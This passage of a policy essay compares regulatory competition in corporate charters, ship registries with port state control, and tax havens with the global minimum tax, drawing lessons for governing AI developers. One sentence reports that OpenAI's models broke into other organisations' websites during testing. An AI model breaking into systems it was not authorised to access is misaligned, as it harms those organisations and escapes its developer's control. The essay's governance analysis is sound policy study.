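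Analysis Group found that 77% of the companies that went public in 2025, and 87% in the first half of 2026, were incorporated in Delaware. By value, Delaware's share was only 7% in 2026, because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman put the 2025 share of companies at 61.8%, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026). Analysis Group leaves out companies worth less than $250 million, which may explain some of the gap.

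Delaware loses little directly when one giant company incorporates elsewhere, because the state caps each company's franchise tax. The cap was $150,000 in 2002. Verstein notes in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* that private companies pay about two thirds of Delaware's charter income. He found that incorporations in Delaware rose about 30% from 2024 to 2025, while the national total stayed flat. The rise began before legislators announced SB 21, so the law is unlikely to have caused all of it.

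Chekroun and colleagues expect the market to split, with widely held companies staying in Delaware and companies with a controlling founder choosing Nevada or Texas. The figures so far fit this fragmentation better than a collapse.

Texas may also be unreliable as a place for lax rules. In 1985 Romano argued that Delaware's dependence on fees reassures companies, because the state would lose revenue it needs if it turned on them. But Texas earns almost nothing from charters. In November 2026 its voters elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, and replaced all three judges on the court that hears appeals from the Business Court. Hinojosa has vowed to reclaim power from big business and will be able to appoint Business Court judges, Drusch (2026) reports in *‘They would have never done it’*. The trading firm Virtu Financial still approved a move to Texas after the election.

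### The federal floor

A company that sells shares to the public must also obey federal securities law, whichever state it chooses. This law includes rules on insider trading and company loans to officers, and works much like a market access condition. Congress can also preempt, or override, state company law altogether.

Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that Delaware's strongest competitor is Washington, because the federal government can take over corporate law. In the 1970s Delaware's courts were easy on insiders who bought out the other shareholders, but they became stricter after the SEC attacked their approach. In 1988 legislators asked the main drafter of Delaware's takeover law why it was so moderate. He replied that an unreasonable law might lead to "the federal government coming in" and taking over. In 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron,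 Congress imposed new governance rules on all public companies. Roe concludes that nobody can tell which direction the states would have raced in on their own, because they have never been free of the threat of federal intervention.

The drafter's remark is good evidence that the threat affected at least one law. Another reason for the moderation, according to Romano, is that Delaware has so many companies that no single one can dominate its legislature. She adds that Congress in the 1980s was as keen as the states to protect managers from takeovers. Kahan and Edward Rock think the threat matters mainly after a scandal, when politicians can win votes by attacking companies.

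In September 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the rule that sets the federal minimum, which requires public companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals, on subjects such as executive pay, to a vote. *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (Hunter, 2026) compares the federal rule with a law that Texas passed in 2025 and a draft that Delaware lawyers published in November 2026.

| | Federal rule | Delaware draft | Texas law |
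|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a proposer must hold | As little as $2,000 | $250,000, or $1 million held jointly by up to ten investors | $1 million or 3% of the votes, whichever is less |
| For how long | Three years | One year | Six months |
| Companies covered | Public companies | Listed companies worth at least $30 billion | Eligible companies that opt in |

Delaware's draft would take effect only if the SEC repeals the federal rule on shareholder proposals. It would let far fewer shareholders make proposals than can now, though its requirements are looser than those in Texas. This suggests that the federal rule has protected a broader right to make proposals than either state would grant on its own.

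### Who pays for bad rules

American states must accept each other's charters, so a strict state can't keep out a company chartered in a lax one. In Holzinger's model, a similar duty to admit other countries' goods produced a prisoner's dilemma. No such duty generally covers AI, and the EU can apply its rules to any model on its market. Strict governments therefore have more leverage over AI developers than a state has over companies chartered elsewhere. But national governments have no equivalent of Congress above them, so nobody can threaten to take AI policy away from the United States the way Congress, in Roe's account, can threaten to take corporate law away from Delaware.

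The bigger difference is who is affected. Romano argues that state competition works because company law has no significant effects on anyone but managers and shareholders, and shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for shares or voting no. When Pennsylvania passed an unusually harsh law against takeovers, investors pressed companies to opt out, and most of the state's public companies did.

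The people an AI system harms often have no stake in its developer. Suppose lax safety rules let a developer release models sooner, raising its value from 100 to 110 but exposing strangers to expected harm of 30. Investors will pay 110 because other people bear the harm. Winter's mechanism, which favours the rules that suit shareholders best, would then push developers towards the lax jurisdiction. Courts could make the developer pay for some of the harm, which would lower its share price, but victims would first have to trace the harm to one developer and win a lawsuit against it, possibly in another country.

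## Ship registries and port inspection

Every merchant ship must register in a country, called its flag state. On the high seas, that country's law governs the ship's safety, crew and pollution, and other governments may board it only in a few exceptional cases. Registration takes paperwork and a fee, and the ship never has to visit the country, so a shipowner can choose a ship's law about as easily as a company can choose where to incorporate. But a badly maintained tanker can badly pollute the coast of a country that had no say in the choice.

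Older seafaring countries mostly limited their registries to ships owned by their own citizens, and many required local crews. An open registry accepts foreign owners. Panama opened its registry early in the twentieth century, and in the 1920s American owners moved ships there to avoid paying American wages and, on passenger liners, the Prohibition ban on serving alcohol. Liberia followed in 1948 with a plan from Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, and Americans managed the registry from the United States. Both countries earned fees, and owners paid little tax and could hire crews wherever wages were lowest.

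On 1 January 2026 the world's ships had a total capacity of 2.5 billion deadweight tons, which includes cargo, fuel and stores. Ships under Liberia's flag had 447 million tons, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. These three registries hold about 45% of world capacity, and Singapore and Hong Kong bring the top five to 58%. Greek companies own 397 million tons, more than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

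### The race up to the 1970s

Shipping met both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race to the bottom, since owners moved ships in response to rules and open registries wrote rules to attract them. By the late 1960s Liberia had overtaken Britain as the largest registry. Two Liberian-flagged tankers ran aground, the *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967 and the *Amoco Cadiz* off Brittany in March 1978. The oil reached British and French beaches, so Liberia faced little pressure from the damage.

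Famous wrecks can't show that the whole fleet was becoming less safe. Liberia had joined the main safety treaties, but a flag state could sign a treaty without checking that its ships followed it. The evidence of a race to the bottom is clearer for crews' pay. Norwegian ships were leaving for open registries, so in 1987 Norway opened a second registry that let owners employ foreign sailors on foreign wages. Denmark did the same a year later.

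### Ports begin to inspect foreign ships

A ship in port is on another country's territory, so the port's government can inspect it without asking the flag state. European authorities first agreed to use this power together in March 1978, in a memorandum signed in The Hague that dealt mainly with crews' living and working conditions. Just as the memorandum was about to take effect, the oil tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground. *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, by the ports association IAPH, describes how the public outcry led governments to cover safety and pollution as well. Fourteen European countries signed the resulting agreement, the Paris Memorandum, in January 1982. According to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, it now has 27 active members, covering most of coastal Europe plus Canada, and has suspended Russia.

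Inspectors apply international treaties on ship safety, pollution, crew training and labour rather than separate European rules, and each authority applies only the treaties that its own country has joined. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), ships whose flag states have not joined a treaty get "no more favourable treatment". Such a ship has no treaty certificate to show, so the inspector examines it in more detail than usual. If it falls short of the treaty's aims, the inspector must restrict it until it offers a comparable level of safety. At ports covered by the memorandum, a flag state's refusal to join therefore gives the ship's owner no advantage and causes delays.

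Port inspection is a market access condition, and it suits ships unusually well. Inspectors can check a ship's engine room, fire doors and crew while it is in port, whereas border inspectors can't see the foreign factories that Holzinger discusses.

Ports also compete with each other. If only Rotterdam inspected strictly, some ships would unload in Antwerp, and the memorandum's preamble mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. Fourteen countries were enough to start, a small k in Genschel and Plümper's terms, because most cargo for Europe has to land somewhere in Europe. Eight other regional agreements now exist, from the Caribbean to the Pacific. The US Coast Guard attends the Paris memorandum's meetings as an observer and runs its own inspections, so it enforces many of the same treaties in American ports even though the United States never joined the memorandum.

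### One inspection, step by step

A 15-year-old bulk carrier under Cameroon's flag that is due to unload in Spain would first get a risk score, which a shared database recalculates every day. On the scale in the Centre for International Law's text, the ship gets 2 points for its type, 1 for being over 12 years old and 2 because Cameroon is among the worst flags on the Paris black list. The total of 5 makes it a high-risk ship. Under a good flag, the same ship would score 3 and count as standard risk. A badly rated management company would add 2 points, and two or more detentions in three years would add 1.

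A ship's score determines how often inspectors visit it. Since 2011, ships with good scores have had fewer inspections, as The Maritime Executive's *Paris MOU* explained when the system was new. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency gives the current procedure in *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026*.

| Risk | Inspectors may visit after | Inspectors must visit after |
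|---|---|---|
| High | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low | 24 months | 36 months |

A ship qualifies as low-risk only if its flag state is on the white list and has passed an audit by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The ship's management company and its classification society, a private body that surveys and certifies ships, must both have high ratings. The ship must also have had no detentions in three years and no more than five faults at any one inspection.

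In every inspection, the inspector first checks the ship's certificates and any faults left over from the last visit, and walks through the bridge, engine room, galley and other areas. If the inspector finds good reason to suspect more serious problems, a more detailed inspection follows. The Cameroonian ship gets the most thorough inspection straight away because of its risk score, and it may not leave port until the inspector has finished.

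An inspector who finds something clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment must detain the ship until the crew or a shipyard removes the hazard. If the port can't provide the repair, the ship may be allowed to go to the nearest suitable yard. The owner pays for the inspection and can appeal, but the ship stays where it is during the appeal.

Under the Centre for International Law's text, a ship with a black-listed flag is banned from every port in the Paris MoU region after a third detention within 36 months. For a grey-listed flag, the period is 24 months. In November 2014, Spanish inspectors in Tarragona detained the *Etab*, which flew the flag of the Comoros, for the third time, and the ship was banned for three months, according to PortNews' *M/V Etab refused access to Paris MoU region* (2014). A second ban lasts at least 12 months and a third at least 24. Another detention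 after that leads to a permanent ban. Owners can't escape a ban by changing the ship's flag or transferring its ownership.

The lists come from a formula. Let N be the number of inspections of a flag's ships over three years and p the acceptable detention rate, which the Paris authorities set at 7%. The two limits are

Np ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)))

The term after Np allows for chance. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so a 7% detention rate would mean 401 detentions, and its limits were 369 and 433. It had 338, which put it on the white list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, above its upper limit of 15, which put it on the black list.

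### Whether standards rose

Inspectors made 16,474 visits in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained 688 ships (4.18% of visits) and banned 19. The white list now has 40 flags, the grey list 19 and the black list 10.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
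| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The largest open registries have detention records much closer to those of Britain and Greece than to those of the worst flags, which is hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom that never stopped. But the white list is easy to get onto, because its 7% yardstick is well above the average detention rate of about 4%. Panama is on the list despite a worse than average record.

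Two well-known accounts of shipping reach fairly hopeful conclusions. Elizabeth DeSombre argued in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that threats of exclusion pulled open registries up to a middling standard. Samuel Barrows called his later chapter on shipping safety *Racing to the Top ... at Last*. Ratings by the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' own association, support this view. They show no more than one weak point out of 19 in any of the five largest open registries, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The criteria include port inspection results and treaty membership, so the ratings are partly based on the same evidence.

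Panama provides a more direct sign that ports influence registries. After it fell to the grey list, it tightened checks on ships seeking registration and targeted risky ships before they reached Paris MoU ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three*. It returned to the white list but lost about 5% of its tonnage. A registry in a pure race to the bottom would not give up business to satisfy foreign inspectors. But Lloyd's List reported that Panama was also expelling sanctioned tankers at the time, which accounts for some of the loss. Catching bad ships just before they reach Europe may also improve Panama's inspection record more than the safety of its fleet.

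It is harder to show that inspections prevent accidents. The Tokyo MOU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris system, made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. According to *Tokyo MOU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the organisation regards a falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, as proof that its work succeeds. But accidents and detentions would both fall if ships became safer for any reason, such as better navigation equipment or the scrapping of old vessels. A better test would compare similar ships that happened to arrive just before and just after an inspection fell due.

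Detention rates fell in Asia and the Pacific in 2025, while the Paris MoU's rate rose for the second year running and remains above its pre-pandemic level. The Black Sea rate reached 9.07%, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A higher rate can mean worse ships, stricter inspectors or better targeting, and Paris MoU officials found no particular kind of fault behind their increase.

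Many flag states leave their legal inspections to classification societies, whose fees the shipowner pays, and insurers generally won't cover a ship that no reputable society has certified. An owner who neglects a ship can therefore lose insurance and customers without a port inspection. The societies' records vary widely. Between 2023 and 2025, Paris inspectors examined ships certified by the Norwegian society DNV 18,350 times and blamed DNV's work in 26 detentions. They examined ships certified by a group of small societies, listed as "other" in the Paris statistics, 342 times and blamed the societies' work in 35 detentions.

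Careful owners may choose strict societies, so these figures can't show how much the societies improve ships. Port inspection also works partly through the private bodies. A badly rated society raises a ship's risk score, and the treaties that inspectors enforce include two on liability for oil pollution. Sinkings and spills lead to expensive claims, so insurers have their own reasons to prevent them, and inspectors probably add least there. Inspectors probably add more on matters that rarely cost an insurer much, such as sewage, rubbish and the treatment of crews.

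### Crews

Breaches of treaty rules on crews' conditions now make up about a fifth of the faults that Paris MoU inspectors record, mostly in health and safety, accommodation and food. In late 2024 inspectors checked wages and contracts on 3,863 ships and detained only 30 over wage or contract problems. The Paris MoU took this as good compliance. But an inspector in port for a few hours sees the payroll the company prepared, and cannot as easily discover that wages stopped after the ship left.

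Cases of abandonment, in which an owner stops paying and supplying a crew, reached a record in 2024, according to Ship Management International's *UN report says trade policy uncertainty, geopolitical tensions and disruption*. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't remove the open registries' main attractions, because the treaties don't require owners to pay Norwegian wages or tax. This may be why the registries could accept stricter safety rules without losing customers.

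### Tankers that never call

Port inspectors can only check ships that call at their ports. Since 2022 Russia has moved much of its oil in a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that avoid Western sanctions and insurers. *Shadow Tankers Rise* (FleetLeaks, 2026) reports an estimate of about 1,000 ships, or 15–20% of the world's tankers. Many pass through European waters on their way to buyers elsewhere. The Paris MoU warned in its annual report that such ships fall outside its system.

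FleetLeaks also describes what can happen when a tanker escapes oversight by inspectors, insurers and a functioning flag state. The *Caroline Bezengi* ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman while carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. The company that owned it had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer came forward to pay for a clean-up that could cost $200–500 million.

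As established registries began to reject these tankers, some of the ships adopted false flags, claiming registration in a country that had never accepted them. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, counted 90 Russian shadow vessels under false flags in September 2025, six times as many as in December 2024. CREA's *113 vessels flying a false flag transported EUR 4.7 bn Russian oil* (2025) also found that such ships carried 13% of Russia's crude in the first nine months of 2025.

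A false flag exposes a ship to boarding. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. European governments began to use this power often. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) reports that they boarded and detained 13 tankers in the first half of 2026, and that the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June. PISM's *The results and limits of European states' interventions* (2026) also uses CREA data but reports a drop from 138 to 48 in the year to July, so both counts fell by more than half.

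Many of the tankers found another flag. Some took valid but weak ones, such as Sierra Leone's, before entering European waters. Sierra Leone is on the Paris grey list with a detention rate of only 5.8%, but that rate doesn't cover tankers that sail past without stopping. Others moved to Russia's registry, which grew 36% to 382 ships between January 2025 and June 2026. Over 80% of the additions were already under sanctions, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Flagged Fleet Expands Amid Sanctions* (2026). ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) points out that a valid flag removes the legal ground for boarding. Russia has also sent warships and aircraft to escort some tankers and threatened to retaliate against countries that detain its ships.

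The problem is wider than Russia. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO has identified 587 ships of all kinds under false flags, up from 529 in April. Of the 529, 356 had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. The IMO adopted guidelines on ship registration in April, but they can't force a registry to check its ships. Chambers's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* quotes the union leader David Heindel, who blames an ambiguity over jurisdiction that "is built into the business model".

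### What would count as a port for AI

For AI, a port would be something that a developer needs and a strict government controls, such as paying customers, a place in an app store or data centres on its territory. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on access to customers, so an American developer gets no more favourable treatment than a European one, whatever agreements the United States has signed. The equivalent of detaining a ship is also possible, at least for a model that runs on the company's own servers. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models for everyone within a day of an order from its own government.

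Port inspectors in 1982 already had treaties to enforce, and Liberia and Panama had joined many of them. AI has no comparable set of agreed technical rules, so each strict government would inspect for compliance with its own, and developers would face the overlapping duties that Lancieri and colleagues describe. New shipping rules aren't easy to agree on either. In 2025, for example, the IMO postponed a vote on emissions.

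Once people have copied a downloadable model, a regulator can fine the developer if it has business in the territory, but cannot detain the model as a port can detain a ship. Dangerous work inside a company also happens before its product reaches a foreign market. OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' websites during testing, when foreign regulators had no product to inspect. Outsiders learn what a developer does before release mostly from records the company keeps, as they do with unpaid wages on a ship at sea.

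The Paris MoU's flag lists would be hard to copy for AI, although some proposals would certify jurisdictions in a similar way. The MoU doesn't grade a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years, and a flag with 30 would need at least five detentions to reach the black list. Few countries have enough frontier developers to produce such numbers, and waiting for a fifth serious failure would be too dangerous if one could be a catastrophe. Governments would therefore have to judge each other's supervision directly.

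Bargaining power may matter more than any of this. Panama could not punish France for detaining its ships, so it improved its record. The United States can impose tariffs on a government that blocks American models, and American developers have a large home market to fall back on. These developers are more like the Russian-flagged tankers, which have buyers outside Europe and a government willing to retaliate. A single European regulator would be vulnerable in such a dispute. If a group of countries inspected together, as the fourteen did in 1982, retaliation would hurt the United States more and withdrawal would cost the companies more sales.

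## Tax havens and the global minimum tax

A multinational company can move its taxable profit abroad about as easily as a shipowner can change a ship's flag. It might transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven, a country that taxes foreign money lightly or not at all, and have its businesses elsewhere pay that subsidiary to use them. These payments reduce the company's taxable profit in other countries and increase its profit in the haven. Wealthy people used havens to keep money in banks that reported nothing to the tax office at home. Governments have worked together against both practices since the 1990s, and American decisions reshaped each attempt.

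### Four decades of falling rates

The average corporate tax rate across countries fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 24% in 2020. The United States cut its federal rate from 46% to 34% in the 1980s and to 21% in 2018. Britain cut its rate from 52% to 19%, and Ireland set its rate at 12.5% in 2003.

This looks like a race to the bottom, and tax comes close to meeting Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions. Companies shift profit in response to rates, and finance ministers often cite other countries' rates when they cut their own. But governments also copied each other because they believed lower rates would help growth, and we can't separate that motive from competition by looking at the average rate.

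Corporate tax revenue in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly rich countries, rose from a little over 2% of national income in 1980 to about 3% just before the pandemic. Many governments removed deductions while they cut rates, and more businesses became companies. The average corporate tax rate has barely moved since 2020, and Britain raised its rate to 25% in 2023. The decline in rates slowed before any country began to collect the global minimum tax in 2024, so that tax can't be the whole reason.

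### The project of 1998

In 1998 the OECD published criteria for harmful tax practices. It defined a tax haven as a jurisdiction with little or no tax on financial and other mobile income that also kept its tax rules or how it applied them secret, failed to share information with foreign tax offices, or let companies register without doing real business there. In June 2000 it listed 35 havens and 47 potentially harmful tax regimes in its own member countries. The havens had a year to promise to end these practices by the end of 2005. OECD members planned joint "defensive measures" against any that refused.

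The United States co-chaired the OECD forum on these practices until October 2000. In *Statement by Treasury Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Regarding OECD's Tax Competition Project* (2000), President Clinton's Treasury secretary welcomed the first six promises as a step towards ensuring that mobile capital "does not subvert national interests".

His successor under President George W. Bush, Paul O'Neill, took the opposite view within months. He wrote that he was "troubled by the underlying premise that low tax rates are somehow suspect", according to The Royal Gazette's *Row erupts over OECD hit list*. Taylor (2001) reported that the EU's tax commissioner publicly regretted the change.

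The United States stayed in the project and renegotiated it. *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs* (July 2001) lists three changes. Havens got four more months to make their promises. OECD members would not act against havens any earlier than against fellow members with similar practices. The OECD would no longer penalise a haven for hosting companies that did no real business there.

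O'Neill had a good argument for the second change. Under the original timetable, small islands faced sanctions from July 2001, while equally secretive OECD members faced none until April 2003 at the earliest. All the G7 governments (seven large, rich democracies) supported this change, and O'Neill noted that other countries had backed the remaining ones too. So the United States did not weaken the project alone, but it had led the forum a year earlier, and its change of side made it easier for reluctant members to support the changes.

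The last change shrank the project the most. A haven could now charge no tax and register any number of empty companies, as long as it answered specific requests from foreign tax offices about particular investigations. A tax office therefore had to suspect someone before it could ask. In O'Neill's own example, a Cayman Islands bank had held more than $150 million for over 1,000 depositors, nearly all of them American, and the US tax authority could prosecute them only because the banker handed over his records. Without those records, it would not have known whose accounts to ask about.

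By 2002 all but seven of the listed havens had promised to exchange information on request. *Hidden Treasure* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) studied bank deposits from 1995 to 2018 and found that this kind of exchange had no statistically significant effect on foreigners' deposits in offshore centres.

### An American law that others copied

Congress took a far stricter approach in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). It requires foreign banks to report their American clients' accounts to the US tax authority automatically, whether or not anyone suspects those clients. A bank that refuses loses 30% of its payments from American sources, such as interest on American bonds.

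This is a condition on market access, like a condition on entering a port, but applied to the American financial market. *The Redistributive Impact of Hypocrisy in International Taxation* (Hakelberg, 2017) reports that every country with internationally active banks signed an agreement to comply. Havens had to change their bank secrecy laws, so they could no longer cite those laws to refuse requests from other governments.

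Other governments soon wanted the same data. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries exchange it with each other. Suppose a French resident has an account in Singapore. Her bank asks where she is resident for tax. Each year it sends Singapore's tax office a report of her balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling shares. That office sends the report to France, where officials can compare it with her tax return. If she holds the account through a shell company that only owns investments, the bank must find out who controls the company.

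The first countries exchanged data in 2017. The system had 125 participating tax administrations by 2025, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026). In 2022 it revealed about €12.6 trillion of foreign-held wealth to tax offices.

The United States has not joined. It sends some information back under its FATCA agreements, but only to some countries, and American banks don't have to report the people behind accounts held by companies (Godar and Vergara, *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, 2026). The United States therefore gets the data it wants on its own taxpayers while its banks can still offer foreigners secrecy. This is the position worth 4 in the first payoff table, where one government is lax and the others are strict. The 30% penalty also deters other governments from withholding their data in response. Hakelberg argues in *The Hypocritical Hegemon*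 that the EU resents the arrangement but fears American retaliation.

### Where the hidden money went

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) compared foreigners' bank deposits in five havens (Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Hong Kong and Macau) with those in non-haven countries, before and after each adopted the standard. Deposits in the havens fell 14% relative to the others. The version published in 2020 reports a fall of 11.5%. Beer and her co-authors, who covered more countries and years and also counted FATCA, found a fall of 25%.

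In the 2018 version, foreigners' deposits in the United States rose about 9% relative to those in other ordinary countries once the first group of countries began collecting data in 2016. The rise was immediate and lasting. The three economists called this result preliminary, and it rests on a single country. American interest rates also started rising in December 2015 while European rates stayed near zero, which could explain some of the inflow.

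Hakelberg and Schaub (2018), in *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation*, found that foreigners' assets in tax havens fell relative to those in other countries after the United States threatened sanctions under FATCA. The gap widened when they counted the United States among the other countries.

*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much financial wealth households keep outside their own country. The total has stayed near 10% of world economic output since 2001 and reached about $13 trillion in 2023, but the places where it is held have changed.

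| Financial centre | Share of offshore wealth, 2001 | Share, 2023 | In the Common Reporting Standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Almost half (until about 2008) | 22% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 20% | Yes |
| Hong Kong | 4% | 20% | Yes |
| Singapore | 7% | 10% | Yes |
| United States | 2% | 10% | No |

The American share grew fivefold, which fits the idea that secrecy attracts money. But Britain and Hong Kong gained more percentage points while taking part in the standard, so staying out can't be the main reason wealth moved. Asian fortunes grew quickly, and their owners may prefer to bank nearby. Offshore wealth is legal if its owner declares it. For undeclared wealth, Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) ranks the United States as the top destination by 2021. The network campaigns against havens, and its estimate depends on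 assumptions about which accounts governments can see.

The gap hurts some countries far more than others. Latin Americans hold 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States, according to Godar and Vergara, while Europeans and Central Asians hold only 13% of theirs there. If American accounts stay mostly secret, automatic reporting covers less than half of Latin America's offshore wealth. It would cover about three quarters if the American data were as good as everyone else's.

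Even with one member missing, the standard made a large difference where tax offices used it well. Before it began, owners failed to report more than 90% of offshore wealth. In Denmark, researchers working with the tax authority estimated that automatic reporting closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap. Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well, because they get poorer data or have less capacity to use it.

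Much of the wealth that remains hidden is in countries that have joined the reporting standard. The wealth that havens report is about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold. A company can avoid naming its owner by telling the bank that it runs an active business. Banks may also pass the reporting duty to small firms that their clients control. Leaked records from one Isle of Man bank show that the bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. Some owners bought British property, which the standard doesn't cover, though 50 countries have agreed to start sharing property data.

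Genschel and Plümper's model predicts that tax cooperation will stall, but countries kept joining the Common Reporting Standard. FATCA had already ended most of the havens' secrecy, so they had less to lose by joining. Only the United States, which had imposed FATCA, could stay out and keep its banks' secrecy at little risk.

### A tax that other countries can collect

Bank reporting doesn't stop a company from openly placing profit in a country with low taxes. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed to Pillar Two, a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. The minimum applies in each country separately, so high taxes in Germany can't make up for low taxes in Bermuda.

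Suppose a group earns 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven collects 5, which leaves another 10 to reach the 15% minimum. The actual rules reduce that 10 a little if the group has staff and buildings in the haven. Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) sets out the order in which three kinds of government can collect it.

- The haven goes first, through a local top-up tax on profits earned within its borders.
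- If it doesn't collect, the country of the group's parent company does, under the income inclusion rule.
- If neither collects, other countries where the group operates share the 10 under the undertaxed profits rule, mostly by disallowing deductions in their own tax calculations. A country with more of the group's staff and buildings gets a larger share.

| Who applies the minimum tax | Haven collects | Parent's country collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
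|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The haven | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The parent's country, but not the haven | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only other countries | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

In the last three rows the group pays 15, so a haven that refuses to collect attracts no extra business and gives 10 to foreign governments. It does better to collect the money itself. The same reasoning applies to the parent company's country. If the United States refused, France or Japan could collect what American groups owed, and a group could escape only by leaving every country that applied the rule. The negotiators expected this backstop to keep the tax working without a large economy. It also needed few participants, because no multinational can easily give up Europe's market.

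### How the American refusal played out

The Biden administration had negotiated the global minimum tax deal, but Congress never enacted it. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum declaring that it had no force in the United States, and told the Treasury to prepare countermeasures. He objected that the deal allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income" (quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*).

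The objection applied most to the backstop, under which France could tax an American group on its profits in Bermuda, or even in the United States if tax credits had pushed the group's American rate below 15%. The dispute had a deadline because a temporary exemption for profits in a parent's home country was due to expire at the end of 2025.

The Biden administration had shared another complaint, about research subsidies. Suppose a company owes 15 in tax on a profit of 100 and gets a research credit of 5. If the government pays the credit in cash even to companies that owe no tax, the minimum tax rules count it as extra income. The company's rate is then 15 out of 105, or 14.3%, and it owes a top-up of 0.75. If the credit can only reduce a tax bill, as the main American one does, the rate is 10% and the top-up is 5. Companies that get the same amount of help from their governments could therefore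 owe very different top-ups.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill with a clause that would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied the backstop. The rates would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to a limit of 20 points. The next month the G7 countries agreed to exclude groups with an American parent from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that American law already taxed these groups enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). Congress then dropped the clause.

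The G7 could not change the tax for other countries, but on 5 January 2026 the 147 countries in the wider negotiating group adopted a "side-by-side" package that carried out the G7's understanding. Milin and Georges write in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the package's criteria mirror existing American law. A country qualifies if it has a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a meaningful domestic minimum tax and a tax on its companies' foreign profits. Only the United States qualifies so far, though others can apply in 2027 and 2028. The negotiating group will review the effects by 2029.

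Governments therefore never tried the backstop against the country most likely to refuse the minimum tax. The threat of a retaliatory tax, which never became law, made that country's allies give way in about five weeks. Governments with strict AI rules risk giving way to similar threats.

### What the exemption is worth

American groups still owe the local top-up tax wherever a country has one, because all groups "remain subject" to it under the package, as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). An American group with 100 of profit in a haven that has adopted the local tax pays 15, like any other group. The exemption also covers only financial years that begin in 2026 or later, and Grant Thornton advises American groups to plan to comply fully for 2024 and 2025.

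The difference appears in havens without a local top-up. Since 2017 the United States has had its own minimum tax on foreign profits, the first in the world. From 2026 it charges 12.6% and credits 90% of the tax a group has paid abroad. On 100 of profit in a haven that collects 5, an American group would owe the United States 8.1 (12.6 minus a credit of 4.5) and pay 13.1 in total, which is close to the global standard.

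But the American tax pools profits from every country. If the same group also earns 100 in a country that taxes at 25%, its foreign taxes come to 30 and its credit to 27. Its American bill before credits is 25.2, so it owes nothing more, and its haven profits are taxed at only 5%. A Dutch group with the same profits would still owe 10 on the haven profits. Milin and Georges consider this pooling the key difference between the two systems, because it leaves American companies more room to use havens.

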